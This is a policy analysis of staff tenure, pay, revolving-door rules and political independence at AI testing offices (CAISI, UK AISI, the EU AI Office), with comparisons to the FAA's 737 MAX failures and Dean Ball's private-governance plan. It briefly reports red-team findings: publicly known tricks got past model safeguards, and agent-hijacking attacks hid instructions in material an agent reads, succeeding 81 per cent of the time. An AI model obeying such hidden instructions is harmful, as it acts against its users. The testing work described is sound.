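| Remedy | Favouritism while in office | Use of contacts afterwards | Recruitment and retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban on joining a lab | Some reduction | Large reduction at first | Probably worse |
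| Higher pay | Some reduction | Little effect | Better |
| Short, paid cooling-off period | Little reduction | Some reduction | Little effect |
| Disclosure of job talks | Some reduction near departure | Little effect | Little effect |
| Second reviewer | Potentially large reduction | No effect | Little effect, if staff are available |
| Right to return to a university or department | Some reduction | Little effect | Easier to recruit, but stays are short |

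Higher pay would do the most to keep people, but if the American centre had forty staff, a raise of $100,000 each would cost $4 million a year, or 40 per cent of its $10 million budget. Base salaries would then be close to those at the labs, but staff would still earn less overall because labs also offer shares. If the raise counted as basic pay, it would also put many testers above the pay threshold for the one-year ban. The Office of Government Ethics can waive that ban for certain posts if the ban makes recruitment unduly hard and waiving it would not create a risk of undue influence.

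A paid cooling-off period costs less because only people who leave receive the money. If five of the forty left for labs each year and the government paid each of them six months of a $195,200 annual salary, the total would be about $490,000. Norway has a similar scheme for some departing ministers and officials. In six months, much of a tester's knowledge of unreleased models and planned tests would go out of date. The cooling-off period would do little about favours she had already done, for the reason given above, though a lab that couldn't wait six months might hire somebody else.

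Disclosing job talks takes little effort, and agencies could extend the three-day rule to every tester. A manager who knew about the talks could reassign the tester's work and check her recent reports. But an official can hope for a job for years before she speaks to the company, and during that time she has no talks to disclose.

Disclosure after officials leave can help watchdogs count how often they return to their old agency on a company's behalf, but at the SEC it did not stop them from doing so. In about five years, former SEC staff filed 789 notices that they intended to represent companies before the agency, some within days of leaving, according to Chicago Booth.

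A second reviewer guards against favouritism in the decision itself, where it does the most harm. The reviewer needs the raw test results and enough time to reach a separate conclusion, because a busy supervisor who signs everything, as in the patent office, adds little. An office could reserve second reviews for its most important judgements, such as whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon. In a small office, the reviewer might have to come from another agency or from Britain's institute. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also suggest that better internal governance may achieve more than changing the length of bans.

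A secondee's right to return to her old job works well only if that job is not at an AI lab. A university scientist with a guaranteed post does not need to please OpenAI to be employed next year, although she may still want to work there. Universities can already lend staff to federal agencies, usually for up to two years with a possible extension of two more. That is long enough to learn the work and do some of it well, but the agency keeps what she learned only if she teaches it to someone who is staying.

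## Is experienced, stable staff enough for effective oversight?

Higher pay and carefully chosen limits on job moves could help an AI testing office keep its experts. But how much those experts achieve also depends on what companies show them, what their superiors let them publish and whether anybody acts on their findings. In 2026 the American testing centre had skilled staff and kept testing models, but it stopped publishing results in June and seems to have had little influence on the government's biggest decisions about AI companies.

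### Helpful, necessary or sufficient

Lewis's study of federal programmes and the research on Brazilian schools both support the claim that long-serving staff help, meaning that an office with them does better than an otherwise identical office without them. A single new office that did well would show that long service isn't necessary for success, and a single experienced office that failed badly would show that it isn't sufficient.

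To test these claims, we need a definition of effective oversight that does not mention staff. An office oversees a developer effectively if it can examine the developer's models, finds serious faults in them, publishes enough for outsiders to check its work, and gets the developer to change something, such as repairing a safeguard or delaying a release.

Experience mainly helps an office find faults, and the benefit depends on how many models the office can test and how many of the reported faults developers repair. Suppose an office tests 90 per cent of important models and developers repair 60 per cent of the serious faults it reports. If new staff find half of the serious faults in the models they test, the office's work gets 27 per cent of all serious faults repaired. If experienced staff find 80 per cent, the figure rises to 43 per cent. But if developers repair only 10 per cent of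 the reported faults, replacing new staff with experienced staff raises the figure only from about 5 per cent to about 7 per cent.

### Three offices compared

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff stability | No permanent head since July 2026; turnover unclear | Interim director appointed in September 2025; turnover unclear | Contract agents can generally serve at most six years |
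| Budget | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | Comes from the Commission's budget; about 140 staff planned in 2024 |
| Access to models | Developers must agree | Developers must agree | Can demand it |
| Power to compel | None | None | Can order changes or a withdrawal, and fine developers |
| Freedom to publish | Told to stop publishing model assessments in June 2026 | Publishes research | Must protect trade secrets |
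| Distance from political leaders | Small; staff report informally to a White House office | Small; its technology chief also advises the prime minister | Small; part of the Commission, under a commissioner |

The British institute's budget is an estimate based on two comparisons with its American counterpart, CAISI. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times. Transformer's funding ratio is lower mainly because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund in CAISI's budget.

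Without a turnover rate for each office, nobody can tell from this comparison whether stable staff produce better results. The EU AI Office's enforcement powers, which began in August 2026, are also too new to judge.

UK AISI has no more legal power than CAISI but appears to achieve more. Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and how they tested it. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. However, companies choose whom to credit, and CAISI's testers may have reported faults privately. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has long supported work on AI risk, so readers would expect Transformer to favour a stronger CAISI.

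Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its apparent success therefore can't be due to distance from politicians, and these ties seem to help its findings reach people who can use them.

### The American centre in 2026

The White House restricted what the centre could say in public several months before anyone reported a plan to move its staff. In May 2026, White House officials told it to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished an executive order on AI. In June, after President Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Both accounts come from unnamed sources in a Wall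 Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models for the government.

The argument for secrecy was reasonable, because a detailed report on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could help attackers. But some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to take control of model testing. They also thought the order assigned work that the centre was already doing to a new group.

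The halt has lasted longer than its stated reason suggested. The White House met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework by early August, according to Axios reporting cited in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, but the centre was still not publishing its research in November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration also refused to give key documents about the framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement with the group to settle a public-records dispute.

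The centre's findings also seem to have had little effect on the government's most forceful action against an AI developer. Days before Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable in June, the centre had apparently tested the model at issue, and the centre's director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. Transformer described the decision as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

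CNA reported that in October an unnamed White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason for moving three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the centre will lose its independence and that officials will change or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which allows more secrecy and pushes privacy and civil rights aside. Political pressure could also make the centre too harsh, because a White House that is quarrelling with Anthropic might welcome an alarming report on one of the company's models.

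Others told the AP that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June make this plausible, since the centre had apparently tested the model but seems to have had little say in the decision. The centre was never very independent anyway, because the Commerce Secretary could already choose and replace its head.

Both predictions could come true. The centre's reports might reach the president sooner while becoming harder for anyone else to check. A good test would be whether the centre publishes a finding that embarrasses the White House or a favoured company. Changes to launches after its private warnings would suggest influence, though outsiders might never hear of the warnings.

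### Which problems would longer tenure have solved?

Congress sets the centre's budget, so keeping staff longer would not have increased it. The centre received $10 million in each of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 financial years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to make the centre permanent would provide $20 million a year. He thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount.

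The money could help the centre keep people, so low tenure may partly result from its other problems. But the administration does not seem to want long careers there. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress that the centre should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". If they stay only two years and need most of that time to learn the job, a larger budget would pay for many more tests without making the staff much more experienced.

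Experienced testers would have had to obey the order to stop publishing and the instruction to report to the White House, just as new ones did. A long-serving manager might have asked for them in writing, or known which congressional committee to tell, but could not have reversed them.

Long service might have done more for the centre's influence in June. An official who had worked with the Treasury and the export-control bureau for ten years might have been listened to when a newer one was not. But no law requires the government or the companies to act on the centre's advice. The lack of a permanent director is a separate problem. A fixed term with protection from dismissal could help prevent short tenures in the post, regardless of how long the testers stayed.

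Longer tenure would probably have helped most with finding faults, but the centre did not obviously lack skill. Transformer reports that the centre's technical staff are widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington.

### What the new institute achieved in its first year

The US AI Safety Institute was about three months old when Elizabeth Kelly became its director. Nobody there could have had long tenure, so its first year under her is a fair test of whether an office needs long-serving staff.

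By August 2024 the institute had agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. In November it and its British counterpart, which was only a year old, published a joint report on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that publicly known tricks could usually get past the built-in safeguards they tested. The two institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1 in December.

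In January 2025 the American institute published research on agent hijacking, in which somebody hides instructions in material an AI agent reads to make it do something harmful. The institute's new attacks succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest attack in the existing test. The finding was useful because a developer relying on the old test would have thought its agent far safer than it was. By the time it was renamed, the institute had also built partnerships with more than 200 universities, companies and other organisations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

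| Result | The institute's first year under Kelly | The centre in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Agreements with two developers | Agreements with five developers |
| Faults found | Weak safeguards; agents that were easy to hijack | None credited in two important system cards; private findings unclear |
| Findings published | Joint reports on two leading models | Public model assessments stopped in June |
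| Developer conduct changed | No clear public example | Little apparent influence on the June restrictions |

An office therefore does not need long-serving staff to gain access, find faults or publish them. The centre had more agreements and institutional experience in 2026 than in its first year, but the public learned less from it.

Senior staff such as Paul Christiano were new to the office but already knew the subject well. Their success suggests that a new office can do good work if it hires experts, but it does not show that beginners could do the same.

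The first year was also an easy test in some respects, because the developers were cooperating, the White House supported the work, and the institute had no old promises to check. Experience will probably matter more when a company becomes evasive or when someone needs to remember what it said three years earlier.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far more power over aircraft makers than CAISI has over AI developers. No American airline can fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. The agency had nearly 60 years of experience when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

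The FAA lets Boeing employees approve much of the work on the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf, and supervises them. This saves the FAA from hiring thousands of engineers, but Boeing pays the people who are supposed to represent the regulator.

Software called MCAS contributed to both crashes. It could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and a faulty reading from a single sensor could activate it. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

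*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) sets out what the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in an 18-month investigation. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) summarises the main factors in what went wrong, including pressure to finish the aircraft quickly, faulty assumptions about its design, a culture of concealment at Boeing and "conflicted representation". The last refers to Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he considered the results catastrophic. At least four of the employees working on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

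Career FAA officials gave the committee examples of managers who had overruled the agency's technical specialists at Boeing's request. One dispute was over whether the 737 MAX's rudder cables had enough protection from engine debris. The specialists had already identified what they saw as a danger, so more years of service would not have solved the problem.

Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Transportation Department's inspector general, who is not part of Congress, also found weak supervision of the Boeing employees who approved designs. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) also reports his finding that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The weaknesses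 were therefore partly in the process itself.

The inspector general also said that the FAA was struggling with limited engineering resources. The agency was experienced, but the engineers who dealt with MCAS may have been too few or too new to the work, so the crashes are not a clean test of staff tenure. They do show that a long-established regulator with strong legal powers can fail when it depends on a company for information. AI testing offices also depend on developers for information, and they usually have much weaker legal powers.

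### Would private overseers defer less?

If a government regulator is likely to defer to industry even when its staff are good, one possible answer is to let other organisations do most of the regulator's work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) is the best-developed proposal of this kind. Dean Ball wrote it while working at think tanks, before he advised the White House and then joined OpenAI.

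Ball starts from public choice economics, which treats a regulator as a group of people with their own incentives. He argues that regulatory capture often happens without corruption, and is especially likely in a complicated technical field where the company knows much more than the regulator. Regulators in that position, he writes, find it hard "*not* to defer" to the companies' expertise.

He does not blame this on poor staff, and accepts that the American and British AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, recruited able experts. If he is right, better recruitment would reduce the gap in knowledge but leave much of the tendency to defer in place.

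Ball also worries about pressure from outside the AI industry. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could lose business to AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. He adds that governments adopt new technology slowly and often underfund their regulators.

Under his plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

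Developers might all choose the most lenient body. Ball would counter this by letting the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the legal protection of every developer that body had certified. Suppose five developers share one lax body, and each has a 5 per cent chance in a given year of causing a disaster that leads the commission to revoke the body's licence. A developer that causes no disaster itself would still have about a 19 per cent chance of losing its protection because of the other four, which gives a careful company a good reason to choose a different body.

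But the same rule could make the commission reluctant to act. If one private body certified most of the leading labs, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

The main reply to Ball is that private overseers would face the same pressure to favour industry, and in some ways more of it. An aircraft maker can't switch to a different FAA, but under Ball's plan an AI developer could leave a strict private regulator for a cheaper or more lenient one. Credit-rating agencies also depend on fees from the companies they rate, and some of their analysts favoured companies that later hired them. An employee of a private AI regulator could hope for a job at a lab just as a government tester can.

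Ball recognises part of this problem. He expects private bodies to recruit from AI companies, so some of their staff may have a financial interest in the companies they oversee. He suggests requiring these staff to sell their shares, keeping people who recently worked at AI companies off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. A government office could adopt similar rules, so they do not seem to depend on private governance.

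Recent practice partly supports the objection. Safety claims about AI still rely on tests by developers or by firms they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The federation wants an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could make them less dependent on the companies they assess. But evaluators under the current voluntary arrangements are weaker than Ball's licensed bodies would be, because no commission backs them.

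Competition could still have one advantage over a single regulator, because unusually generous verdicts from one private body would stand out if several examined similar models. A single regulator's verdicts may have no others to be compared with.

Congress has considered something similar. A draft of the Great American AI Act would move CAISSI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors, Transformer reported. Leading developers would have to use a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Government staff would do fewer tests themselves, but they would need enough experience to recognise a bad audit and enough support from their superiors to revoke the auditor's licence.
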